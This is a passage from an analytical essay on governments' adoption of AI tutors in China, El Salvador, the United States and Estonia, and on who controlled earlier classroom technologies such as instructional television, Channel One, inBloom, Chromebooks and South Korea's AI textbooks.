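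The guidance is not entirely consistent, since it also recommends "digital teachers" to answer questions where human teachers are scarce. It warns against bias that could marginalise minority viewpoints, but suggests picture books that let young children talk to characters from "revolutionary culture", meaning the Communist Party's history. The 2026 plan promotes AI tutoring much more strongly. If officials follow the plan where the two conflict, Chinese students will soon get many more of their answers from AI.

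The plan is poor evidence of what happens in classrooms, because it sets goals for 2030, names no supplier for the political models and gives no count of schools that use them. Beijing has required its schools to teach at least eight hours of lessons about AI a year since autumn 2025. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that a research institute under China's internet regulator had built a chatbot trained on Xi Jinping's political thought, for use at a research centre and not in schools. Neither project shows that ordinary schools have political tutors. Researchers have, however, documented that Chinese chatbots already refuse many political questions, whoever asks them.

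Chinese officials also sometimes back down under public pressure. In 2019 a primary school in Zhejiang province had pupils wear headbands that supposedly measured their attention, and the local authorities suspended their use after an outcry online. Parents can evidently stop the use of a device, but campaigning against the political course itself would be far riskier.

Even if China builds the political models, their effect is hard to predict. The new politics textbook changed students' attitudes only modestly. A tutor that can respond to students' arguments might persuade more, but students would know whose views they were hearing, which could make them wary.

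### El Salvador's deal with xAI

El Salvador, which once tried to reform its schools with television, is now trying AI. On 11 December 2025, President Nayib Bukele and xAI (2025) announced that Grok would tutor more than a million students in over 5,000 public schools within two years. xAI promised "curriculum-aligned" lessons that would adjust to each student's pace. Bukele described El Salvador as "a testbed for innovation". The government and xAI planned to develop the system together and to produce datasets and methods for use in other countries.

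The announcement left out the price, who would write the tutor's instructions, who would own the datasets and how either side could leave. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) noted that xAI gave no technical details. A longer version of the announcement, in AI Spectrum India's *El Salvador and xAI launch first nationwide AI-powered education system*, promised that the partners would establish frameworks for governance, auditing and safety, but did not say who would enforce them.

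Aligning a tutor with the curriculum determines which topics it covers, but not how it explains them. A student might ask about El Salvador's civil war, which lasted from 1980 to 1992. Bukele has called both the war and the peace accords that ended it a farce. Many families who lost relatives would give a very different account. The ministry or xAI could decide which version the student hears, and the announcement does not make clear which would.

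Both partners have shown they are willing to control wording. Bukele's government has banned "inclusive language", wording that avoids treating masculine forms as the default, from state schools. xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's instructions in 2025, sometimes after Musk disliked its answers. The ministry could apply this ban to every reply from a tutor by adding one instruction. There is no public evidence that either partner has steered Grok's lessons in El Salvador.

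Oversight within El Salvador looks weak. A 2025 law set up a National Artificial Intelligence Agency to regulate and supervise AI. The agency was operating in August 2026 but did not yet have a website, according to *El Salvador* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Bukele's party holds 54 of the 60 seats in the Legislative Assembly, which abolished presidential term limits in July 2025. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's 'MechaHitler' Grok Backs El Salvador to Bring 'AI-Powered' Education* refers in general terms to critics who fear that an AI system in classrooms will give the government another means of surveillance and ideological influence.

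The World Bank also has some influence. In March 2026 it approved a $501 million loan to El Salvador to improve teaching in grades 2 to 11 (World Bank, 2026). Dinero's *Assembly approves over US$501 million to modernize education system with technology* reports that the country's Assembly ratified the loan with 56 votes. The loan covers about 47% of the programme's $1,065 million cost, according to figures in *Accelerate Learning in El Salvador with Digital Innovation*, a page from Early Warning System, which tracks development loans. The Bank's announcement mentions AI but names no product.

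The Bank releases the money as the government shows progress in learning, effective use of technology and stronger institutions. This is better than paying for laptops that may go unused. But depending on how the Bank measures effective use, it could give the ministry a reason to increase the time children spend on a platform whether or not they need it.

People who believe the project has harmed them can complain to the Bank's Inspection Panel. The panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies, so a complaint would be an indirect way to challenge what a tutor says about the civil war. Foreign lenders can still get Bukele to change his technology policy. El Salvador became the first country to make bitcoin legal tender in 2021 (Newsday), but it made accepting bitcoin voluntary in January 2025 to get a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

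### What the results from 171 schools show

In September 2026 Bukele announced that students in 171 public schools with AI tutors had scored about as well in reading, mathematics and science as the average student in Germany or Sweden. They had taken PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test for 15-year-olds that lets individual schools compare themselves with national averages. *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel* (Minero, 2026) reports that the students took the test in June and that their results were compared with European scores from 2022.

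National results published the same week were far lower. El Salvador averaged about 385 in science, 366 in reading and 346 in mathematics on the 2025 PISA test. (El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) swaps the science and mathematics scores, but that does not fit the small gains it reports over the 2022 scores of 373 in science and 343 in mathematics.) Germany averaged 475 in mathematics in 2022, 129 points above El Salvador's 2025 average.

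PISA's scale originally had a standard deviation of 100 points, so the gap is about 1.3 standard deviations, five times the gain in the Sierra Leone trial of Google's tutor. That trial lasted only eight weeks and the Salvadoran pilot offered much more than a tutor, so a larger gain is possible. But if the pilot's students had started at the national average, their improvement would have been one of the fastest in the history of schooling. It is more likely that many of them started well above it.

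The way the government chose the schools makes this more plausible. Bukele said that the 171 schools were not a representative sample (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*). They joined because they had adequate buildings, internet access and communities willing to take part. Only 1,198 students took the test, an average of seven per school, so the scores depend heavily on which students took it. If teachers put forward their best students, for instance, the scores would make the schools look better than they were.

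Besides the tutors, the pilot included better infrastructure, internet connections and training for teachers. Bukele himself said that the improvement could not be credited to the tutors alone. He said that teacher attendance at the pilot schools rose from 76% to 97%, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s AI Education Pilot Coincides With Teacher Attendance Rising* (2026). Over a 200-day school year, that would give students 42 more days with their teacher, which could raise scores even if the tutors had no effect.

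The AI system may have contributed to that rise, because teachers had to use the platform, which presumably made absences easier to spot. If so, some of the improvement in results might have come from monitoring teachers, which a cheaper attendance system might also have done.

It is unclear which tutor the students used. The scheme began with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and Minero reports that the 171 schools had taken part for little more than a year. Both start dates fall before the xAI deal. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education*, a government-friendly article in El Salvador in English, says that the tools are being developed with Grok, the American company Kira Learning and the South Korean company I Hate Flying Bugs. It does not say which of these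 the tested students used.

Even if the pilot schools got Grok on the day of the announcement, their students would have used it for only about six months before the test. The scores are not evidence that Grok works, so xAI should not get credit for them without records of what each school used.

According to Bitcoin News, the World Bank called the results promising but cautioned that they did not describe the whole school system. Periódico Equilibrium's *Banco Mundial reconoce avances en la educación en El Salvador* (2026) quotes the bank as saying that substantial improvements are possible "even in the short term". The bank's view is reasonable, because something probably went well in these schools. The average Salvadoran completes only 7.4 years of education, according to El Salvador Info's *El Salvador’s Education Ministry Confirms AI Integration*, so the government has good reason to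 try something ambitious.

The government is expanding the programme before anyone has worked out what made the difference. On 18 September a school in Ahuachapán became the 1,001st to join, according to Diario La Página's *Centro Escolar Los Toles es la escuela 1,001 del programa de tutores* (2026), and Bukele wants to reach every public school within 18 months. The expansion would be an ideal chance for a proper trial. The ministry could draw lots to decide which of the remaining schools join first, then compare them with those still waiting. It could also give some schools everything in the programme except the tutor, to test whether the tutor itself makes a difference.

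Such a trial would still not detect slant. A tutor could teach fractions well but give a one-sided history of the civil war, and a test of reading, mathematics and science would not reveal the bias.

### American orders, videos and mandates

In the United States, states and districts decide what schools teach, and federal law forbids the Department of Education from controlling the curriculum. Two orders that Trump signed in 2025 could still affect AI tutors, though neither was written with tutors in mind.

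In the first, *Ending Radical Indoctrination in K-12 Schooling*, issued in January 2025, Trump told officials to plan how to withhold federal money from schools that teach "gender ideology" or "discriminatory equity ideology". The second label includes the idea that the United States is fundamentally racist. He also revived a commission to promote "patriotic education", which includes an "ennobling" account of the country's founding. Supporters think this corrects a slant schools had already adopted, while critics think it replaces that slant with a different one.

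Under the outcome account of indoctrination, teaching a critical or a patriotic history is indoctrination only if it leaves students unwilling to consider the other. A threat to withdraw money makes students less likely to stay open to both, because a school worried about its funding may stop teaching the debate altogether. The federal government supplies only about a tenth of school budgets, but few districts could easily do without that money.

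Americans have successfully resisted some of this in court. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a Department of Education letter that had threatened schools' funding over programmes that took race into account. The letter was separate from Trump's order but had a similar aim. The plaintiffs included the AFT, the teachers' union that later wrote the standards Microsoft accepted.

The second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed in July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A developer may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order does not cover school districts, but it would presumably cover an AI tutor bought for the schools that the Department of Defense runs for military families. A developer that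 changed its model for federal customers might well sell the same version to everyone else.

The difficulty is who decides what counts as neutral. Trump's order singles out "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as the ideology to keep out of AI, so developers can probably tell which slant officials will look for. A developer worried about a contract might make its model avoid discussing racism, and a student who asked about segregation could then get a vaguer answer.

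Two of the order's practical terms are better than anything in the El Salvador announcement. Developers can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Federal contracts must also state that if an agency ends the contract because the developer broke the rules, the developer pays to remove the model. School districts could ask for both terms without adopting Trump's view of bias.

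Officials have also promoted political material directly. In 2023, Florida approved children's videos from PragerU, a conservative media organisation, for optional use in classrooms, and Oklahoma and several other Republican-led states followed. In one cartoon, Christopher Columbus tells two time-travelling children that being taken as a slave is better than being killed.

In June 2025 the White House and the Department of Education launched an exhibition with PragerU that features AI-animated videos of the signers of the Declaration of Independence. The animated John Adams says that facts do not care about our feelings, which is close to a slogan of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro. The real Adams said that facts are stubborn things while defending British soldiers in court in 1770. The meaning is similar, but a child could think that Adams had taken a side in a modern argument.

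Critics could identify that sentence because the video is public and the same for every viewer, unlike the conversations an AI tutor would have as Adams. The exhibition's effect on what children believe is unknown.

Republican-led and Democratic-led states also require particular content. Florida's 2023 history standards include the point that enslaved people developed skills they could sometimes use for their own benefit. Illinois has required schools since 2020 to teach the contributions of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people to history. California passed a law in 2021 to make ethnic studies a high school graduation requirement, but the requirement depended on funding that the state left out of its 2025 budget. Texas has gone further and written its own lessons.

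People disagree fiercely about these requirements, but they mostly come from ordinary politics, conducted in public. With an AI tutor, the supplier would also have to turn Florida's sentence about skills into instructions for the model, and decide whether the tutor should mention it once in a long account of slavery or every time a student asks. Unlike the standard, those instructions would probably not be public.

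### Estonia's partnership with OpenAI

Estonia's government has a more modest aim: it wants students, who were already using chatbots, to learn to use them while still thinking for themselves. President Alar Karis announced the programme, called AI Leap, in February 2025. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to Estonian schools in the 1990s. The plan was to begin that September with 20,000 students in the tenth and eleventh grades and 3,000 teachers, then add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers.

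A foundation backed by the state and private donors runs AI Leap, and OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT Edu. The International Business Times article describes the product as a tailor-made ChatGPT for every secondary-school student and teacher. OpenAI's announcement in February 2025 named the product and the year groups that would get it first, but didn't give the price or explain who could change the tutor's instructions or how Estonia could leave the agreement. xAI's announcement left out the same details.

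Estonia's circumstances offer more protection than the announcement does. It has competitive elections, and Reporters Without Borders ranked its press the second freest in the world in 2025. Teachers follow a published national curriculum but are largely free to choose their materials. The students are about 16 or older. When the government announced the programme, it was also in talks with Anthropic, which suggests it did not want to depend on one company.

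Estonia still has a problem that no contract with OpenAI is likely to solve. About a quarter of its people speak Russian as their first language. Waight and colleagues found that models tend to give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with a controlled press. If the pattern holds for Russian, a student in Narva who asks in Russian about the Soviet annexation of Estonia could get an answer more favourable to Moscow than a classmate who asks in Estonian, even though neither the Estonian government nor OpenAI intended it.

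### Who can inspect, object and leave

The table compares the four countries on who writes the content, who can inspect it, who can object and who can end the arrangement. The entry for China describes the plan because so little is known about what happens in practice.

| Country | Who writes the content | Who can inspect it | Who can object | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | The ministry sets the political course, and developers build models that must pass state review | Mainly the state, though anyone can read the plan | Parents, with some success over gadgets but at great risk over politics | The government and the Communist Party |
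| El Salvador | The ministry sets the curriculum, and xAI and other companies build the tools | The ministry and the companies; the World Bank follows the results | Parents and journalists, with few allies in the Assembly; the Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints about the loan | In practice the president, on terms that the announcement does not give |
| United States | States, districts and their suppliers, under pressure from federal funding and purchasing | Anyone can read state standards, but seldom a tutor's instructions | Voters, school boards, unions and the courts | A district can drop a supplier, and a court or a later president can undo an order |
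| Estonia | The state sets the curriculum, teachers choose materials and OpenAI supplies the model | The foundation and OpenAI, as far as the announcements show | Voters, parents, teachers and a free press | The government and the foundation, on terms that the announcements do not give |

The countries differ least in who can inspect the content. A parent in Tallinn is barely more likely to be able to read a tutor's full instructions than a parent in San Salvador. Democracy helps mainly after somebody discovers a slant, because the parent in Tallinn can then report it to a newspaper, an opposition party or a court without much fear.

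The right to end an arrangement also becomes less useful as a programme grows. El Salvador could probably still replace Grok fairly easily, because its government also works with two other suppliers. Switching will be much harder if a million students have years of records in xAI's system and teachers have planned their lessons around it. The best time to agree on who keeps those records and who pays for a change of supplier is before the remaining 4,000 schools join.

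## Who ended up steering earlier educational technology?

El Salvador has tried to transform its schools with foreign technology before. In 1969 it began teaching by television, with American money and a model from American Samoa. In that project and five others, from the 1960s to 2025, whoever paid for or supplied the technology usually set the terms, and schools could at most accept or refuse them. But teachers, parents or legislators ended or sharply reduced three of the six projects.

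### Television in American Samoa

In 1961 the Kennedy administration appointed H. Rex Lee governor of American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific. Most of its elementary schools had one room and no walls, and none of the teachers held a mainland teaching certificate. Lee, who had taken a French course by television, got $40,000 from Congress to study whether television could improve the schools. He asked the National Association of Educational Broadcasters to do the study, and it recommended making television the main form of instruction. Hack Education (2015), summarising a 1981 book by the communications researcher Wilbur Schramm and colleagues, notes that nobody seriously considered training the teachers better or hiring American ones.

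Congress paid for the studios and for 26 new schools, only four of which were ready when broadcasts began in October 1964. The studio teachers, mostly from the mainland, each made 10 to 15 programmes a week. Students watched for about two hours a day, but the broadcasts shaped the rest of the day too. Each came with directions for the classroom teacher on how to prepare the class and what to say afterwards, rather like the scripts that teachers at Bridge, a chain of low-cost private schools, later read from tablets. If a class had not understood fractions, its teacher could not spend another day on them, because the next broadcast would go ahead anyway.

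The project also ignored the broadcasters' advice on language. They had recommended that children learn to read in Samoan first and study English as a second language, but after third grade the project treated English as the language of instruction. Lessons in every subject could use only words that the English course had already taught, which must have made science hard to explain.

President Lyndon Johnson visited in 1966 and said that Samoan children were learning twice as fast as before. Nobody could check this, because the children hadn't been tested before television arrived. Officials first surveyed students and teachers systematically in 1972. That year, 70.6% of fifth graders said they learned better with television, but only 23.5% of twelfth graders did.

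A reporter writing for the Alicia Patterson Foundation in the early years of Samoa's instructional television found that most local opinions of it were favourable. Faleali'i (1976), in *A Study Of The Attitudes Of Public School Teachers Toward Instructional Television*, still recommended using it in elementary schools. But teachers resented losing control of their classrooms. In 1973 policymakers let them decide whether to use each lesson, and the schools used fewer and fewer. High schools had stopped altogether by 1975, and by 1979 the studios made only one series.

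Schramm and colleagues concluded that the test scores did not show whether television had succeeded or failed, only that it had not worked "the expected miracle". They also argued that excitement about television helped persuade Congress to spend more on Samoan schools. Spending per pupil rose from $50 in 1961 to $1,041 in 1980, far faster than inflation.

### El Salvador's television reform

Johnson promoted the Samoan model in Central America, and in 1968 he announced American support for educational television in El Salvador. Walter Béneke, the education minister in El Salvador's military government, had admired Japan's educational broadcasts and was already planning similar ones. The reform eventually received $11 million in American grants and loans, $5 million from the World Bank and $2 million from other governments.

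The ministry chose the content, with help from industry representatives. Social studies textbooks presented the government as guiding the country towards prosperity, and teachers had to lead discussions of the "indigenous problem" and its solutions. In the lessons, which began in 1969, a television teacher taught for 20 minutes, and the classroom teacher then explained difficult points and answered questions. By 1972 most students in public middle schools within reach of the signal learned their main subjects this way.

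Teachers were open to television at first, but the reform made their jobs harder. The government abolished fees in these grades, and enrolment rose by 35%. Many teachers then had to teach a morning group and an afternoon group for little extra pay. Some also felt humiliated in front of their students, who tended to assume that the well-dressed television teacher was right and the local one was at fault.

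The teachers' union held its first big strike in 1968, before the broadcasts started, mainly over benefits and respect. When it struck again in 1971, its grievances included the reform, and only 5 of the 45 schools that researchers were monitoring operated normally. The government kept broadcasting lessons during the strike, "as if to show the system could function without teachers", according to the historians Lindo-Fuentes and Ching.

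The government killed two supporters of the 1968 strike, and after 1971 the security forces often targeted union leaders. Lindo-Fuentes and Ching argue that the school reform and other authoritarian projects sharpened class tensions and helped push the country into civil war. Television was only one of many causes, but it gave thousands of moderate teachers a reason to organise against the government.

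The ministry gradually abandoned the lessons in the late 1970s and early 1980s. By then many sets no longer worked, and guerrillas had bombed transmission towers. During the war the government's political communication officers took over the broadcasting station, and the recorded lessons were lost. The new college that had trained teachers for the reform became an army barracks.

The US government's aid agency hired Schramm's team at Stanford University to evaluate the project. Schramm was a leading advocate of educational television, and his reports had helped convince Johnson that the Samoan project worked. *Instructional television in the educational reform of El Salvador*, a report on the pilot, found that students liked the lessons and that teachers were generally favourable. *Television and Educational Reform in El Salvador* (Ingle, 1973) reported higher scores in reading and general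 ability.

The reform also brought new textbooks and teacher training, so nobody could say how much of the improvement came from television. The results from El Salvador's 171 schools with AI tutors have the same weakness. The reform's supporters had promised savings, but the cost of running schools rose by at least 13% per student, even without counting the equipment.

### Channel One

In 1989 the American entrepreneur Christopher Whittle offered secondary schools free television sets, video recorders and a satellite dish. In return, schools had to show students Channel One, a daily programme with ten minutes of news and two of advertisements. The three-year contract required schools to show it on 90% of school days, according to Consumer Reports' *Captive Kids*. Over a year, a student would see five to six hours of advertisements, about a full school day.

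Whittle's company chose the news, and advertisers paid for it. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a 30-second advertisement cost $150,000, so the company could earn up to $600,000 a day if it sold all four daily slots. Teachers could preview each programme and discuss it with the class, but they could not cut the advertisements.

National associations of parents, principals and school administrators joined the debate, and most urged schools to refuse Channel One, Education Week (1989) reported. New York banned it from its public schools. California's schools superintendent, Bill Honig, told Walsh (1989), "We are given these kids in trust; we can’t sell access to them." North Carolina's state board argued that districts were illegally letting a company choose part of the curriculum, according to Education Week (1990).

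Most of this opposition failed. Walsh (1993), in *Whittle Fights To Open Door for Channel One in N.Y*, reported that about 12,000 schools showed the programme. The company said that over 99% of the first 4,500 schools whose contracts came up for renewal had renewed. *Anti-Channel One Crusade Is Failing*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, took the programme's growth as evidence that its critics had lost the argument. Many schools probably liked it, but they may also have renewed because leaving meant losing their televisions.

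Leaving Channel One was costly in San Jose, where Overfelt High had been the first public school in California to show the programme. A judge had refused to ban it there but said that students must be able to opt out. The school board voted to drop Channel One in 1993, yet the school was still showing it three years later. In 1996 the board voted again, and most members said they would spend up to $70,000 to replace the equipment (Walsh (1996), in *Calif. District, First To Show Channel One, Tunes Out*). By then, according to the principal, support for the programme among the school's teachers had fallen from about 90% to 66%.

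The advertisements probably influenced students at least a little. Greenberg and Brand, writing for ASCD, an American association of educators, compared 373 students at schools with Channel One with 454 at similar schools without it. Viewers knew more about the news stories the programme had covered, and they rated all five advertised products in the test more highly. They were also about 4% more likely on average to say they would buy the advertised brands, but no more likely to have bought advertised products recently.

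Viewers also scored 17.3 on a materialism scale from 5 to 35, compared with 16 for non-viewers. The researchers had not surveyed either group before Channel One arrived, so the viewers might already have been slightly more materialistic. A three-year study that Whittle paid for could have partly resolved this uncertainty, but its researchers did not have permission to study the advertisements.

In a later experiment, 240 middle-school students remembered an average of 3.5 advertisements a week but only 2.7 news stories, according to *Attention to Ads Seen in Channel One Study* (Tonn, 2006). *Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting* (Austin, Chen and colleagues, 2006) also found that students had bought an average of 2.5 advertised items in the previous three months. These purchases are weak evidence that the advertisements worked, since teenagers who had never seen Channel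 One also bought sweets and soft drinks. Students who had a lesson on how the media work remembered more of the news and were more sceptical of advertisers. Some students were mistaken about their school's part in making Channel One, so they may have thought the school was behind it.

Whittle sold Channel One for $250 million in 1994, and it closed in 2018 after changing hands several more times. Cuban's *Whatever Happened to Channel One?* attributes its declining audience mainly to anger about the advertisements. Cheaper televisions and students' access to news on their phones may also have contributed. Other companies had copied the model. *Commercial Activities in Schools* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes schools that got free computers from ZapMe! in return for showing advertisements. Over the next few years, 13 states passed laws on commercial activities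 in schools, according to a follow-up GAO report.

### inBloom and the parents' revolt

inBloom handled students' records and did not write lessons. The Gates Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation, two large American charities, paid $100 million for a shared system that would store schools' records in one format and let teaching software from any company use them. The founders hoped this would help small companies compete with the big publishers. Teachers would get materials suited to each student's results. Nine states joined at first.

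The software was open source, so anyone could read and copy its code, but inBloom insisted on storing the data centrally. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) draws on interviews with 18 people involved in the project or the debate about it. James Peterson, who ran technology for a school district in Illinois, had asked inBloom to let districts run their own copies. He recalled being told that inBloom did not want 50 copies around the country, and thinking, "Well, you’re probably not going to have one."

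Parents feared that companies would use the data for advertising, or that old records would harm their children's prospects. inBloom also launched at a bad time, in February 2013, a few months before Edward Snowden revealed how much data American intelligence agencies collected. Rupert Murdoch's News Corp, which was caught up in a phone-hacking scandal, had bought most of the company that helped design the system. Not all teachers objected. In one Colorado district, teachers' union officers pleaded with the school board to support inBloom, while conservative activists made it an issue in their campaign to win control of the board.

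Within seven months, only three of the nine states remained (Campus Technology, *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom*, 2017). Parents sued over New York's plan to share data, and although a court dismissed the case, the publicity helped turn the state against inBloom. In early 2014, New York's legislature pulled out and ordered the deletion of any data already stored (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2014). inBloom announced its closure that April (Herold, *inBloom to Shut Down Amid Growing Data-Privacy Concerns*, 2014). It had not operated long enough for anyone to measure whether it helped students learn.

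Besides closing inBloom, the parents' campaign led state legislators to introduce over 400 bills on student privacy and companies to sign a pledge on how they would use student data. But inBloom was a nonprofit with open code, and schools then bought closed systems from many separate companies. Bulger told Campus Technology that most of these systems would fail the tests that critics had applied to inBloom. inBloom might have failed even without the campaign, since the companies that already managed schools' records did not want to give up control of them.

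### Chromebooks and Google Classroom

Google released Classroom in 2014, the year inBloom closed. Google's Chromebooks had been on sale since 2011. Schools paid for these cheap laptops, mostly built by other manufacturers, and for a licence to manage them, but Google gave schools Classroom and its other basic education software free. By 2017, according to The New York Times, more than half of American school students used Google's education apps. Chromebooks' share of the mobile devices that American schools bought had grown from under 1% in 2012 to more than half.

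Bulger and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no large educational technology initiative had succeeded in American schools, but by then most of those schools used Google's products. Google won over individual teachers, who recommended the products to colleagues, and districts adopted them one at a time, so Google did not need nine states to sign up at once. Parents who objected could complain to their own district, but legislatures had no single contract to cancel.

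Teachers and schools still chose the lessons, so Google had much less influence over content than the Samoan studios or Channel One had. But Google controlled the software and could change it through updates. That power seemed minor when an update changed how students handed in homework, but it mattered more in August 2026, when Google used it to add a chatbot to Classroom.

Most objections before then were about data and cost. New Mexico's attorney general sued Google in 2020 over children's privacy, and the two sides later settled. In 2022 Denmark's data regulator banned one municipality from using Google's products in schools, but soon suspended the ban to allow time for changes. Campaigners complained that Google stopped updating Chromebooks after a fixed number of years, which forced schools to replace laptops that still worked. In 2023 Google extended updates to ten years. This pressure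 improved Google's terms but did not make schools much less dependent on it.

In January 2026 NBC News reported on internal Google documents made public in lawsuits over social media and children. In a 2020 presentation, Google described its investment in schools as a way to bring children into its "ecosystem" and build lifelong loyalty. Google said the documents misrepresented its work. The documents are good evidence of what some people at the company hoped to gain, but they don't show how many students stayed loyal. The best-known figures on Google in schools measure its market share, not how much students learned.

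### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea's AI textbooks are the closest precedent for today's AI tutors. In 2023 the education ministry announced digital textbooks that would adjust exercises to each student and show teachers how the class was doing. Private publishers wrote them to fit the national curriculum, and the ministry approved 76 titles in mathematics, English and computing. Schools were due to start using them in March 2025.

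More than 50,000 people signed a parents' petition against the plan in 2024, many of them worried about screen time. Teachers' unions said the ministry was rushing. In December 2024 the National Assembly, which the opposition controlled, voted to strip the products of their status as textbooks. The acting president vetoed the bill, but the ministry made the products voluntary for the first year, and only about a third of schools chose to use them. Adoption ranged from nearly every school in Daegu to fewer than one in ten in Sejong.

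Teachers and students complained of technical problems, factual errors and extra work. In August 2025, two months after a new president took office, the Assembly again voted to reclassify the products from official textbooks to supplementary material, and this time the change became law. Schools could still use them, but the products lost most of their government support. The number of schools using them fell from roughly 4,100 in the first semester to 2,100 in the second.

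The news site Rest of World reported that the government spent over 1.2 trillion won (about $850 million) and the publishers about 800 billion won ($570 million). Several publishers took legal action, arguing that they had invested because the state had promised them a market. Four months of use was too short to show whether the textbooks helped students learn, so the Assembly's decision was a judgement about cost, haste and trust, not evidence that AI tutoring fails.

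### What the six cases have in common

| Case | Who paid | Who chose the content | What teachers did | Who objected | How it ended | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa, from 1964 | US Congress | Studio staff, mostly from the mainland | Followed directions for each broadcast | Teachers and older students | Teachers gained the choice in 1973 and used it less and less | Opinions from 1972; test scores with no baseline |
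| El Salvador, from 1969 | The government, the US and the World Bank | The ministry, with advice from industry | Explained the broadcasts and taught larger numbers | The teachers' union | The ministry gave it up around the start of the civil war | Scores, attitudes and costs, by a team whose leader favoured television |
| Channel One, 1989–2018 | Advertisers | The company | Showed the programme under contract | Parents' and educators' groups, some states | Closed after 29 years | News knowledge, recall, and attitudes to brands |
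| inBloom, 2011–2014 | Two charities | Nobody; it stored data | Would have received materials matched to students' results | Parents, school boards and legislators | Closed 14 months after its launch | Nothing about learning |
| Chromebooks and Classroom, from 2011 | Schools bought the laptops; Google gave the basic software free | Teachers and schools | Set and collected work | Privacy campaigners and regulators | Still in use | Mainly market share |
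| South Korea, 2025 | The government and publishers | Publishers, with the ministry's approval | Used the textbooks and their dashboards | Parents, unions and the opposition | Lost textbook status within five months | Mainly how many schools used them |

Schools did not write the main terms in any of the six cases, and in Samoa and El Salvador they could not refuse them. American schools could turn down Channel One or Chromebooks, but a single school had little chance of changing the contract. Funders did not always get what they wanted either. Congress did not see the dramatic improvement it had hoped for, and the Gates Foundation lost its data system.

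Free equipment led to lasting dependence less often than critics tend to assume. How much a school relies on a product for other work seems to matter more than its price. Samoa and El Salvador stopped using televisions that other people had largely paid for, because teachers had little other use for them. Channel One let schools use its equipment for other programmes, which made it harder to give up. Schools depend on Chromebooks even though they pay for them, because students use them in nearly every lesson.

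Williamson and colleagues warned in 2024 that once AI becomes part of a school's routines, the only way out will be to dismantle those systems completely. The warning fits Google's software better than products used for one purpose, about which it is too pessimistic. San Jose expected to replace Channel One's equipment for $70,000, and some 2,000 Korean schools dropped the AI textbooks from one semester to the next.

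Objectors won in Samoa after nine years, and won much faster against inBloom and in South Korea. In each of these cases, a few officials or legislators could change the whole project, and the objectors persuaded them. The Salvadoran government could also have changed course at any time, but it treated its critics as communists. Channel One and Google were harder to stop because thousands of districts had made separate decisions. In a democracy, a big national project is probably easier to reverse than a product that spreads one school at a time, though it may look more threatening. Six cases are too few to be sure of this.

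The people who paid for a project often influenced what researchers measured too. Whittle's company kept the study it funded from examining advertising, and an advocate of television led the evaluation in El Salvador. None of the research measured whether the lessons changed students' political beliefs, so the six cases provide useful evidence about who gains control of classrooms but little about indoctrination.

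### Mexico's television schools

These projects are well known largely because people fought over them. Successes that caused little dispute attract less attention, and a district that rejected a bad contract leaves historians almost no evidence. Generalizing from the famous cases will therefore make educational technology look worse than it is. Uruguay's public agency Ceibal may be one of the less noticed successes, and Mexico's television schools are another.

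Mexico began teaching by television in the late 1960s, at about the same time as El Salvador, and still does. Its *telesecundarias* teach about 1.4 million students aged 12 to 15, a fifth of the country's students in that age group. The government produces the lessons centrally. A typical hour has a 15-minute broadcast followed by 35 minutes of classwork with a teacher, who covers every subject using a printed guide. This is very close to the Samoan model.

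*Scaling Education to Marginalized Populations* (Fabregas and Navarro-Sola, 2025) studied television schools that opened between 1980 and 2000. Much like the study of China's politics textbook, it compared year groups in areas where more or fewer of these schools had opened. Where many had opened, the share of people who finished lower secondary school rose by eight percentage points, and adults' hourly earnings were about 8% higher. The schools cost roughly half as much per student as ordinary ones.

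Most of these students would otherwise have left school after the primary grades, so much of the benefit came from having a school at all. But the lessons themselves also seem to have been reasonably good. Borghesan and Vasey estimate in *The Marginal Returns to Distance Education* that the average student learned more mathematics and Spanish in a year at a television school than at a traditional one.

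The Samoan experience, then, does not show that centrally produced lessons are bound to fail. One likely reason for the difference is that television in Samoa took control away from teachers who already had classes, whereas in Mexico it mostly went to places with no secondary school, where few teachers had any control to lose. The Mexican government also kept improving the lessons for decades, while the Samoan studios were trying to produce thousands of programmes a year from the start.

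Public ownership protected Mexico's schools from commercial capture, because no company could withdraw their lessons or add advertisements. But the national government, rather than parents or local teachers, controlled the lessons, and one party governed Mexico continuously until 2000, so the state could still have captured them. The two studies measured education, earnings and test scores, and did not examine how the history lessons portrayed that party.

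### How far the comparison with AI tutors holds

AI tutors resemble these earlier technologies mainly in how they reach schools. A government or company makes a large promise, pays much of the early cost and sets the terms before anyone has good evidence. El Salvador has now adopted classroom technology this way twice. Teachers may again have to support lessons they did not choose, and students may assume that their school endorses whatever appears on the screen.

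AI tutors may remove one of the worst features of television teaching, its fixed pace. Broadcasts continued even when a class was confused, but an AI tutor can explain fractions five times in five different ways, and can do so in Samoan. If the Samoan teachers' main complaint was the rigid timetable, they might have welcomed a tutor that they could pause or redirect, but they would have had less reason to welcome one that followed a fixed sequence set by the ministry.

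AI tutors are harder to inspect than classroom television, because their conversations are private and differ from student to student. A parent in El Salvador in 1972 could in principle have watched the same social studies lesson as every seventh grader in the country. Anyone in the room could see Channel One's advertisements, and researchers could list every product it promoted over four weeks. Channel One's opponents still lost most of their disputes, even though what they objected to was easy to see.

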